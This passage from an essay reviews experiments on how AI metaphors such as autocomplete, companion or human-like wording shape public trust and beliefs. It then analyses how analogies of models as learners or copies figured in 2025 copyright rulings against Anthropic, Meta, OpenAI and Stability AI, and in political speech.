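These experiments compared the metaphors only with each other, not with a plain description. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added a version that simply called crime a problem. It also included versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could reinforce either metaphor. Participants ranked five policies and scored one point for each enforcement policy in their top two. In the largest of the four experiments, with 1,026 Americans, the average score was 1.05 among those who read the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the plain version. None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whatever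 the wording. In the second experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that this result depended on one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. In their earlier research, people had rated the policy at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but in 2014 a new group rated it at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of Steen and colleagues' data with a new experiment and coded the policy both as enforcement and as reform.

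| Neighbourhood watch counted as | Beast group choosing enforcement | Virus group choosing enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 54.4% | 61.1% |
| Reform | 34.0% | 29.6% |

*The same 876 first choices under each coding, calculated from the frequencies that Thibodeau and Boroditsky report.*

Under the old coding, the virus group favoured enforcement more, the opposite of the original finding. Under the new coding, the original pattern returned but was much weaker. The new coding is reasonable because it reflects what people thought of the policy at the time, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already noted that the policy was ambiguous. But in a sample this size, chance could easily produce a gap of 34.0% to 29.6%. The gap became statistically significant only in a model that also included age, sex and politics, and that model's coefficients imply about zero effect among men. The evidence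 is firmer for the narrower result that 32% of the virus group chose neighbourhood watch, compared with 20% of the beast group.

Another experiment avoided the disputed policy by asking 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of the beast group and 53.4% of the virus group, a gap of 7.6 points, compared with 18 in the first experiment. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that the metaphor made more difference than political party, but in this experiment the gap between Republicans and Democrats was larger, at 22 points.

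### How much a metaphor usually changes

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, is a better guide than any one of them. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 experiments on political topics with 34,783 participants. They measured the size of each effect as

d = (average with the metaphor − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

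where the standard deviation shows how widely people's answers vary. The overall effect was 0.11 in the direction that the metaphor suggested. To see what that means, suppose that half the readers of a plain text support some policy. With an effect of 0.11, about 54% of those who read the metaphor would support it.

| Kind of metaphor | Experiments | d | Support, if it was 50% without the metaphor |
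|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 55 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Concepts | 36 | 0.22 | 59% |
| Both | 91 | 0.11 | 54% |

*Effect sizes from Brugman and colleagues. The last column assumes that opinions follow a bell curve.*

Calling a political debate a battle is a metaphor in words. A metaphor in concepts is a way of presenting a whole subject, such as covering an election as a game by reporting who is ahead, with or without sporting vocabulary. The larger effect of metaphors in concepts may come partly from content, because an article about who is ahead reports different facts from one about the candidates' policies.

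People usually compare a neural network to autocomplete or a brain in order to explain it, so effects on beliefs are especially relevant. These effects were larger than those on attitudes (0.29 compared with 0.10). The ten experiments that measured people's intentions found no significant effect overall, and none of the 91 experiments measured actual behaviour.

Even these modest figures may be too high. Smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, and the average effect was 0.13 in journal articles, compared with 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book. The meta-analysis covers only work published up to 2017, before ChatGPT, and it leaves out the original beast and virus experiments because they had no non-metaphorical version.

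### A machine, a tool or a companion

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the autocomplete analogy in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The machine video used an illustrated example to explain that language models write by predicting the next most probable word. The tool video showed uses such as summarising text. The companion video suggested that models could be social partners and might connect with people. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

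People who watched the companion video gave models an average overall rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. They rated models higher on cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), while ratings for physiological capacities stayed close to 1 in every group. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, which is good evidence that people can infer more from a description of AI than it states.

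The machine video did not lower the ratings, although the cognitive ratings were well above the bottom of the scale. Its viewers felt more positive about language models than people who had seen no video (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident of getting models to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Kelsey Piper worries that people use the next-word description to dismiss AI, but these viewers were, if anything, less dismissive. However, the video only explained how prediction works. The experiment did not test the effect of adding a judgement, as a columnist does by writing that a chatbot is just autocomplete.

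In this experiment, the companion video made models seem most human-like, but its viewers reported the least trust in what models produce, at 4.31. Viewers of the tool video reported the most, at 4.77, and the other two groups were in between. This differs from what critics of human-like language often fear, which is that people who see a mind in a machine will trust it more.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a task. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses gave the wrong answer, and half contained a contradiction. One, for example, said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then mentioned a complete ban on diving in the area.

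The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but people gave the same answer as Theta at similar rates in every group, from 74% to 77%. The tool group, which had reported the most trust in the first experiment, agreed with Theta least often, though the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. People's reported trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it.

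The machine video helped in one situation. When Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched that video agreed with its answer 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. But chatbots often give false answers without contradicting themselves. Participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers at least as often as with its right ones, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the videos changed that.

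Using the system also weakened the companion video's effect. People who rated cognitive capacities right after the video gave an average of 5.83, while those who first worked through the questions with Theta averaged 5.41. Using a product may undo part of the impression a description gives, although Theta made so many mistakes that people may simply have found it unimpressive.

Showing people how a model behaves may not give them an accurate picture either. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at a university ten GPT-4 answers to the same question, to make the model's randomness visible. They found no statistically significant change in trust or in how human-like the model seemed, but a study that small could have detected only a very large change. In interviews, some participants said they checked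 the answers against one another. One participant said that disagreement between answers would lower their trust, but also took the variety as a sign that the system knew a lot.

### The same facts in human-like words

The companion video made different claims from the others, so its effect may have come from those claims and not from the comparison. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, tried to isolate the effect of wording by keeping the claims the same in short pitches for fictional products. Two of the researchers, Inie and Emily Bender, are critics of human-like language, so they were testing their own concern.

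The 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and the UK, chose between two products of the same type, such as two recommender systems, in each of eight pairs. One product in each pair, picked at random, was described in human-like terms, and the other was not. Some participants chose the product they would trust more for their own use, some chose the one they expected to give its users better output, and others answered both questions. Overall, they were no more likely to choose a product described in human-like terms. The effect of the wording seemed to vary with the type of product, and age was the only personal characteristic that correlated significantly with a preference.

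Inie and colleagues used four kinds of human-like wording, including biological terms such as "neural nets" and "neurons". This wording is only loosely related to the brain comparison, because readers who see "neurons" in a pitch are not being told that the product learns or fails as a brain does. Another limitation is that participants had to pick one of two products even if they trusted neither. Some explained that they had chosen the lesser of two evils.

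In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave participants much more to read: seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plain language. In the human-like version, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do"; in the plain version, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The researchers had 815 participants after excluding people who did badly on a comprehension test.

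An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it cannot show that there is none. Hou and colleagues therefore used a measure that can count in favour of no effect:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if wording makes no difference ÷ probability of the data if it does

A ratio above 3 is commonly treated as moderate evidence. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures gave at least moderate evidence that human-like wording made no difference, and the other was inconclusive. The articles about catastrophic risks did make people more negative about AI's impact on society, with the data about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. One reading session can therefore change people's opinions, but human-like wording had little or no immediate effect.

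The evidence on language models alone is less complete. The results favoured no difference on seven of the 13 measures, were inconclusive on five, and gave weak evidence of an effect on how people expected AI to compare with human teachers. The inconclusive measures included how much responsibility people assigned to the AI itself and whether they feared losing control of it, two of the most important questions in the dispute over human-like language. The measure of losing control may also be insensitive, since even the articles about catastrophic risks did not clearly change it. Participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

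Hou and colleagues also tested whether human-like language spreads from articles to their readers. They asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading, and counted the human-like expressions. They found strong evidence that the two versions of the articles about language models did not differ in their effect on readers' wording.

### Precise machines and friendly chatbots

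Replacing human-like wording with machine-like wording does not necessarily make people more cautious. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read a news story about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. The story emphasised either progress or risk, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way.

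People who read the progress version trusted AI more, as one would expect, but the machine-like wording also increased trust. Someone who accepts its description of AI as precise and objective could be misled as badly as someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend, because chatbots can invent references.

In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages and then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to Kai, which had a human picture and a warm style, and others to InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and gave concise answers. People who used Kai felt more strongly that they were with somebody and that they had a relationship with the chatbot. Silva Luna and colleagues estimate that these feelings led to somewhat better evaluations of the chatbot. This second effect is less certain because the researchers could randomly assign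 the chatbot's style but not the feelings. They acknowledge that their sample was probably too small to measure weak indirect effects.

The contrast with Hou's results suggests that human-like features may influence people more in a conversation than in an article about AI. This possibility also fits the cases of delusion among chatbot users that Bender and Inie describe. Critics who want to reduce such harm may achieve more by changing the wording of chatbot responses than by changing how journalists write about chatbots.

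In both German experiments, people who scored higher on "AI competence" evaluated AI more positively. This may not mean that people trust AI more when they understand it better, because the score combined knowledge of AI with use of it and attitudes towards it, so people who already liked AI would tend to score higher. Chen's machine video is better evidence about the effect of teaching, because people were randomly assigned to watch it. The video made people feel more positive about language models and rely less on self-contradictory responses.

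### What a finding of no effect can show

Small effects are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of size d between two groups, researchers need roughly

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

By this formula, a study needs about 1,300 people per group to detect the meta-analysis's average metaphor effect of 0.11, and about 9,800 to detect the effect of 0.04 for metaphors in words. Hou and colleagues had about 360 readers for each version of the wording, enough to detect an effect of about 0.21. Their results therefore count against a large immediate effect of human-like language but don't rule out one of the usual size. An effect that small could still matter if a phrase reaches millions of people or a vote is close, but it would not justify saying that the phrase prevents people from seeing what AI is.

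Experiments that last less than an hour are also weak evidence about the effects of years of exposure. By 2026 nearly all the participants must have read or heard many descriptions of AI as learning, thinking and deciding. If those descriptions have already had their effect, seven more pages in the same style may change nothing, and seven pages in a plainer style may be too few to reverse it. Bender and Inie are worried mainly about this accumulated exposure. A single session can't rule out a cumulative effect, but that is not evidence for their view.

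Most of these experiments recruited people who take online surveys for money, some of whom answer carelessly. Careless answers blur the differences between groups and can hide a real effect. Silva Luna and colleagues planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every item in more than one block of questions. That would have removed about three quarters of the respondents in each experiment, so they excluded only those who did it in five or more blocks.

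Nikolova and Angrisani's *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (2025) used a better sample, drawn from a panel that represents the US adult population. Of those invited, 70% took part, and the final sample had 1,491 people. They read short news items about advances in language, medicine and dating. One group read about advances involving AI, and the other about advances from other kinds of science. People trusted the AI advances less, with the largest difference in dating and the smallest in medicine. The experiment did not compare different ways of describing AI, but researchers could use the same panel to do so.

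A larger gap is that these experiments mostly measured trust and opinion, which don't show whether someone has been misled. A person who trusts a chatbot more after watching a video may have moved closer to the right level of trust or further from it. To tell the difference, researchers need questions with known answers, as in Chen's task with Theta. None of these AI experiments compared a neural network to a parrot, a lookup table or a marble machine, and none recruited legislators or officials, so their results can't be applied to those analogies or audiences without further assumptions.

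### A more decisive experiment

The most direct test would be to ask people to predict what a system will do. Each analogy suggests particular wrong predictions, so researchers could check whether people who have just been given the analogy make them more often than people given a literal description of the same length.

| Comparison | Mistaken prediction to test for |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | It can't solve a mathematical problem that nobody has solved before |
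| Parrot | It can't follow the rules of a language invented a minute ago |
| Database | It will give the same answer every time someone asks the same question |
| Brain | After one user corrects a mistake, it won't repeat the mistake with other users |
| Marble machine | Its makers can work out in advance everything it will do |

Every group should answer all five questions. If people who hear the database comparison do worse only on the question about repeated answers, the comparison has probably misled them in the way its critics expect. If they do worse on all five, they may just have learned less. Some groups should hear the comparison with a warning about where it fails. If it misleads only people who don't hear the warning, writers can keep using it as long as they include the warning.

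Participants should then use a real system for a task in which checking an answer takes time and a mistake costs them part of their payment. Researchers could see whether those who made the wrong predictions also checked too little or refused reliable help. They should also ask participants which rules they would support, since Kempt and Lavie predict that the parrot comparison reduces demand for regulation. The researchers should repeat the questions some weeks later, and give some groups the same comparison several times in between.

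If the effects on predictions are as large as the meta-analysis found for beliefs, about 190 people per group would be enough to detect them. Effects on support for regulation may be closer to the average for attitudes, which would take about 1,600 people per group. A sample that large is expensive but feasible for studies of the public, and not feasible for studies of legislators. With 100 officials per group, researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger.

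Researchers could collect more data from a small number of officials by asking each one about many systems, described in different ways. A parliament's research service could also test analogies in its ordinary work. It could send half of the offices a version of its next AI briefing with a familiar comparison and the other half a version with a literal description, then compare what their staff ask for, which amendments they draft and whether those amendments address something the system can do.

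## Analogies in court rulings, legislation and official speech

There is little experimental evidence on how analogies affect the people who make and apply rules. But judges have to publish their reasons, so a reader can remove an analogy from a ruling and check whether the remaining reasons still support the result. This test is imperfect because a comparison may have persuaded a judge who then found better reasons to write down. Copyright cases suit the test best because whether a model learns from a book or copies it can matter legally.

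### Teaching children to write

In the United States, copying a protected work without permission is legal if it counts as fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. The first factor favours a "transformative" use, one with a new purpose. In June 2025 two judges on the same California court applied these factors to language models, two days apart.

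In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. The authors introduced the comparison with human learning, arguing that using books to train Claude was like using them to train a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought it unthinkable to charge people each time they reread a book, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. "Like any reader aspiring to be a writer", he wrote, the models had trained on books to create something different.

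Alsup had other grounds for calling the training transformative. Anthropic's software filtered what Claude produced, and the authors did not allege that any user had received a copy of their work. He compared the filtering to the limits on Google Books, which shows only snippets of a book. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the models held compressed, almost word-for-word copies of the books, and still ruled that training them was fair use.

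Alsup relied more on the comparison with people when he considered the effect on the market. The authors said that language models would cause an explosion of competing books. He replied that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well". In his view, copyright law exists to encourage new works, not to protect authors from competition.

Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models. He called the comparison to schoolchildren an "inapt analogy" because teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He suggested that generated biographies of Lyndon Johnson might not hurt sales of Robert Caro's, but would hurt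 sales of lesser-known ones. Generated crime novels would probably not trouble Agatha Christie's publisher, but they could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

The schoolchildren analogy leaves out speed and volume, which the authors were complaining about, but Alsup's legal position doesn't depend on it. If copyright never protects authors from lawful competition, a million new books do no more legal harm than one. He cited a 1992 case in which a games company had copied a console maker's code to find out how to make compatible games. Chhabria answered that the company had copied only to reach functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect, whereas a language model writes better because it has trained on authors' creative expression. The two judges disagree about the law, and the analogy illustrates Alsup's side. Still, Alsup spent only a few sentences on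 competition, and without the analogy he would have had to explain why a very large number of new books should count no more than a few.

The Mass Law Blog also objects to Chhabria's approach. It suggests that legislation, such as collective licensing, may address such broad harms better than rulings in individual cases.

### An analogy that helps either side

Chhabria also rejected the comparison with a human reader when he considered the purpose of Meta's copying. Law professors supporting the authors had argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose. Chhabria replied that a model predicts a missing word, updates itself according to whether it was right, and repeats this billions or trillions of times. "This is not how a human reads a book", he wrote. On this question, the difference helped Meta because it made the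 company's use of the books look more transformative.

The plaintiffs compared models to human learners in both cases and gained nothing by it. Anthropic and Meta both won on training, even though the judge in Anthropic's case accepted the comparison and the judge in Meta's case rejected it.

Chhabria also weighed the technology's scale both for and against Meta. He compared Meta with an imagined professor who copies a book for one student. Meta had built a tool that anyone could use to write, research or program, and it could multiply creative expression far more than teaching individuals does. This favoured Meta when he considered the purpose of the copying, but the same capacity to multiply text was the main danger in his analysis of market effects.

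Meta made an argument similar to the "only maths" one. It said that training merely gathers statistics about word order, word frequency, grammar and syntax, and so does not exploit the books' creative expression. Chhabria disagreed, because authors express themselves by choosing and ordering words, and statistics about those choices are a product of that expression. He contrasted Google Books, whose search would work equally well on books full of gibberish, with a language model, which has to be trained on good writing. Meta's description of training was accurate enough, but it did not settle the legal question of whether the company had used the authors' expression.

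| Factor | Anthropic's training copies | Anthropic's pirated library | Meta's copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Fair | Not fair | Fair |
| Nature of the work | Not fair | Not fair | Not fair |
| Amount copied | Fair | Not fair | Fair |
| Effect on the market | Fair | Not fair | Authors gave too little evidence of harm |

*Which way each factor pointed, according to Alsup (the first two columns of results) and Chhabria (the last).*

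Chhabria ruled for Meta even though he thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The thirteen plaintiffs had not mentioned a flood of competing books in their complaint and offered no meaningful evidence of one. Meta's expert had found that Llama 3's release had no visible effect on their sales. Their other arguments also failed. Even prompts designed to extract training text got no more than 50 words of any of their books out of Llama. Consistent with this, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had stored very little of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. J.K. Rowling could have brought a stronger case, because the model had stored much more of *Harry Potter*.

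The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a summary of the ruling, records that Chhabria also counted the public benefit of Meta's models in the company's favour. He stressed that he had not ruled that Meta's training was lawful, only that these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments". So although his rejection of the schoolchildren analogy did not change who won, it could matter a good deal to later plaintiffs, who now know what evidence to bring.

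What Anthropic had to pay depended on whether downloading counted as a separate use from training, not on whether a model resembles a child. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use and ruled that it was not fair. This is compatible with his comparison of a model to a human reader, since he noted that people may have to pay to get a text in the first place. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the parties settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion, which covered only the company's past liability for pirated works. Chhabria, by contrast, judged Meta's downloads from pirate libraries by the training they served, and so found that copying fair too. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them.

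In a May 2025 pre-publication report on AI training, the US Copyright Office rejected the argument that training is fair use because it resembles human learning. First, it said, people may not copy whatever they like in order to learn, so a student cannot copy every book in a library for her own education. Second, people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training involves perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale.

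The Office's first reason is the better one, because it accepts the comparison and shows that it does not support the conclusion AI companies want. A human learner still has to buy or borrow the book. The second reason confuses two kinds of copy. The files that a developer assembles for training are exact, but measurements of memorisation show that a trained model retains most books very imperfectly. The Office advises Congress and does not bind the courts, so its report could influence judges only by persuasion.

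### Whether the weights contain a copy

In November 2025, judges in Munich and London considered a different comparison, between a trained model and a copy of the works it trained on. In the German case, GEMA, a society that manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine well-known authors. As Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains, GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI answered that its models do not store particular texts, and that their weights reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole.

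The Munich court largely agreed with GEMA. According to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it was convinced that the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and it held that memorising them was itself an act of reproduction. European copyright law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", so a file of weights can count as a copy even if no one can read the lyrics in it.

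Evidence about the models' output supported the finding. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage stating that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". Differences in these probabilities compound over a long passage. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 99.9% would reproduce a 100-token verse about 90% of the time, but at 90% per token it would do so about once in 38,000 attempts.

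OpenAI also relied on the text and data mining exception in German and European law, which allows people to copy works in order to analyse them automatically for patterns. The court refused to apply it, reasoning that memorised lyrics do not help anyone to analyse anything and amount to a copy left in the finished model. The distinction between finding patterns and keeping text had a direct legal effect. The court did not need an analogy to draw it, because it could compare the lyrics with ChatGPT's output.

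The judges applied the legal definition of a copy, not the comparison with human memory implied by the word "memorise", which comes from psychology. OpenAI might have won under that comparison, because a person who learns a song by heart infringes no copyright. Another human-like term, "hallucination", was equally unimportant to the ruling. The court dismissed GEMA's complaint that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters. MME (2026) explains that alterations caused by "so-called" hallucinations did not interfere seriously enough with the writers' professional lives.

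An analogy could still cause trouble when someone has to carry out the order. The court told OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics of nine songs on any infrastructure in Germany. An engineer could quickly delete the lyrics from a database, but to comply, OpenAI may have to retrain a model or run it from another country.

MME reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and HLC lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges pointed to a Hungarian case, then before the EU's highest court, in which a publisher is suing Google over answers from its chatbot, Gemini. In November 2026 an adviser to that court suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, though such opinions do not bind the judges.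 A rule about answers would also reduce some of the argument in court over what weights are, because judges could compare an answer with the article it allegedly copies.

A week before the Munich ruling, London's High Court decided that a different model was not a copy. In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), the picture agency Getty Images alleged that Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had used 12 million of its pictures for training. BusinessCloud reports that Getty dropped its main claim because it could not prove that the training had taken place in the UK. This left Getty arguing that bringing the model into the country was like importing pirated goods.

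Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this, holding that a model "which does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an "infringing copy". William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". This resembles Alsup's comparison to an aspiring writer, and could be read as showing that the London court saw the model as a learner while the Munich court saw it as a copier.

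But Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that the two sides had agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights store no visual information from the training pictures. Smith therefore did not have to decide whether the model was more like a student or a photocopier. William Fry goes too far in taking the ruling to show that model weights in general "store nothing", because the ruling covers one family of image models, on facts nobody disputed in court. If Getty had shown that some of its photographs could be recovered from the weights, Smith would have faced a question much closer to the one in Munich.

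The appeal will not settle whether the model stores copies, either. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on what "infringing copy" means when the article is an AI model, calling this "a pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Getty wants the phrase to cover a model whose making involved unlawful copying, even if no copy remains in it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. A judge could adopt Getty's reading while accepting that the weights store nothing, so an analogy about storage would not help her choose between the readings.

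### How a term might steer a law

Lawyers and policymakers can choose from many more comparisons than the few that reach copyright courts. The researcher Matthijs Maas collected 55 terms for AI and sorted them into five groups in *AI is Like…*, written for the Institute for Law & AI.

| What the terms describe | Examples |
|---|---|
| What AI is | Brain, black box, alien, trick |
| How it works | Pattern-matcher, optimisation process, agent |
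| How people relate to it | Tool, animal, slave, blurry JPEG of the web |
| How people use it | Adviser, judge, weapon, strategic asset |
| What side effects it has | Pollutant, driver of catastrophic risk |

*A selection from Maas's list. Autocomplete and the stochastic parrot share the entry "pattern-matcher".*

Maas argues that a term can influence how a technology is treated at five points: when engineers and investors decide what to build, when academics choose which effects to study, when an issue reaches the political agenda, when officials look for ways to address it, and when legislators and judges apply the law. He does not recommend one comparison over the others. He thinks an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose.

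Some analogies rest on factual claims that an expert could test. Maas discusses a group of American lawsuits in which plaintiffs described image generators, including Stable Diffusion, as "sophisticated collage tools" that store their training data as compressed copies. Critics of the lawsuits preferred to compare such a generator to an art inspector, who takes every possible measurement of a picture but does not keep it. Whether a particular model stores a compressed copy of a particular picture is a factual question, but the contrasting analogies may make it look like a matter of perspective. Getty accepted in London that Stable Diffusion's weights stored no such visual information, while the American plaintiffs based part of their case on the opposite.

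Maas's historical examples are suggestive, but most have other explanations. In the early 1950s Soviet ideologues attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, as a bourgeois pseudoscience and rejected its comparison of people with machines. Soviet researchers came to treat computers as aids to human thought rather than as thinking machines, and Maas suggests that this held back work on AI. But the same anti-American campaigns damaged genetics and linguistics, so hostility to the West may have mattered more than the comparison itself.

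The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* highlights another of Maas's cases. The American military spoke of "cyberspace", which made the internet sound like a place to fight in, alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas argues that this helped to justify giving the armed forces a role in cybersecurity and creating US Cyber Command. That is plausible, since people who hear of a new territory are likely to ask who will defend it. But it is hard to say how much the word contributed, because foreign attacks on American networks would have given the military a reason to get involved whatever people called the internet.

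Maas also gives "killer robots" as an example of a vivid term that achieved little. Campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines seem to have benefited from drawing attention to the injuries these weapons cause. "Killer robots" is at least as frightening, but it has been less effective in building support for a ban, presumably in part because of governments' military interests. Maas cites the original beast and virus experiment as evidence that metaphors sway policy, but later versions found weaker effects or none.

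Maas's discussion of AI as a "product" is more useful to legislators, because the law already covers products. Officials who think of an AI system this way may apply safety rules written for goods. Those rules mainly cover what a company sells, so Maas worries that they will miss dangers that arise during development. They may also miss harm to fundamental rights, which is unlike an injury from a faulty appliance. The EU's AI Act shows that legislators can borrow from product law without accepting all its limits. Its rules for high-risk systems follow European product legislation, including the CE mark used on toys and appliances, but it also requires some organisations to assess effects on fundamental rights and places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The product analogy probably influenced the Act's structure more than the concerns it addresses.

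Maas expects a similar contest over Section 230, a 1996 provision of American law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. If courts liken a chatbot to a search engine, its maker will probably be protected, but if they treat it as a creator of content, its maker can be liable for what it writes. Each comparison is only partly accurate. A chatbot with web search may quote a stranger's defamatory post in one sentence and invent an accusation in the next, and the search-engine comparison fits only the quotation. A court that asked who created each statement would not need to classify the whole product.

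### What officials say

Politicians do not have to explain their reasons as fully as judges do, and they may use a comparison only after they have made up their minds. In a July 2025 speech presenting his administration's AI plan, for example, President Donald Trump argued that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book they train on. He said that a person who reads a book gains knowledge without breaking copyright law. Alsup had made the same comparison in his ruling a month earlier, but Trump could also propose legislation.

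Trump also said in the same speech that paying for everything was impractical and that China would not do it. Both would be arguments against compulsory payment even if models learned in a completely different way from people. The comparison with human learning added a moral argument by suggesting that the companies were doing no wrong. The comparison had no immediate legal effect, because the written plan he was presenting contained no rule on copyright.

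In that speech he also complained about the word "artificial". At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, Sinha reports, he proposed calling advanced AI "super intelligence" instead and told world leaders that whoever wins it "wins". Sinha presents this as another broken metaphor and argues that such language distorts how people understand the technology and derails law and policy.

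"Super intelligence" is a claim about capability more than an analogy. Researchers generally use the word for systems that far exceed human abilities, so applying it to the whole field credits ordinary chatbots and image generators with abilities they lack. But Trump's argument in that speech relied on comparing AI development to a race. If only one country can win, rules that slow a country down look dangerous. He made this point first with "AI" and then with "super intelligence", and it works equally well with either term. A critic would do better to question whether there will be a single winner than to object to the name.

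The name would matter more in a statute because, as Maas points out, a legal definition of AI determines which systems a law covers. If a legislature replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout its laws without defining the new term, courts would have to decide whether a program that scores applications for housing benefit was still covered, and the program's owner would have a good argument that it was not.

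## Proposed replacements and ways to check an analogy

Several critics of the familiar analogies have proposed replacements. The main ones compare a language model to a library catalogue, an actor or a plant. Other critics prefer to check the comparisons people already use, change the wording around them, or add a second comparison to correct the first.

### Print, markets and library catalogues

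*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print and internet search, which let people use information that others have gathered. It also compares them with markets and bureaucracies, which condense a complicated society into something people can act on. A buyer who knows the price of wheat does not need to know about the harvest, but the price may leave out the carbon emissions from growing the wheat. A model likewise condenses an enormous body of text and loses much of the detail.

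They prefer this comparison because it directs attention to problems that societies have faced before. People worked hard to establish libel laws and peer review after the arrival of print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators after the rise of modern markets. A legislator who thinks of models this way will ask who owns them, whose work they draw on and who loses when they leave something out. The comparison also doesn't make models sound trivial, since print played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution.

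It also gives a useful prediction about capability. Developers train models to do well on average, which tends to make them worse on rare cases. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026, Farrell and Cosma Shalizi cite Daniel Berliner's argument that a model can sort thousands of public comments on government proposals into broad themes but is poor at noticing the one that raises a new problem, which may be the one officials most need to read. An agency could check this by planting a few such comments. But given the mathematical proofs of 2026, it is too strong to say that models are poor at anything new.

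Farrell and Shalizi illustrate the risk of simplification with the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants there sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the result at a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how a system that looked so technical was hurting them. People whom a model serves badly may have the same difficulty.

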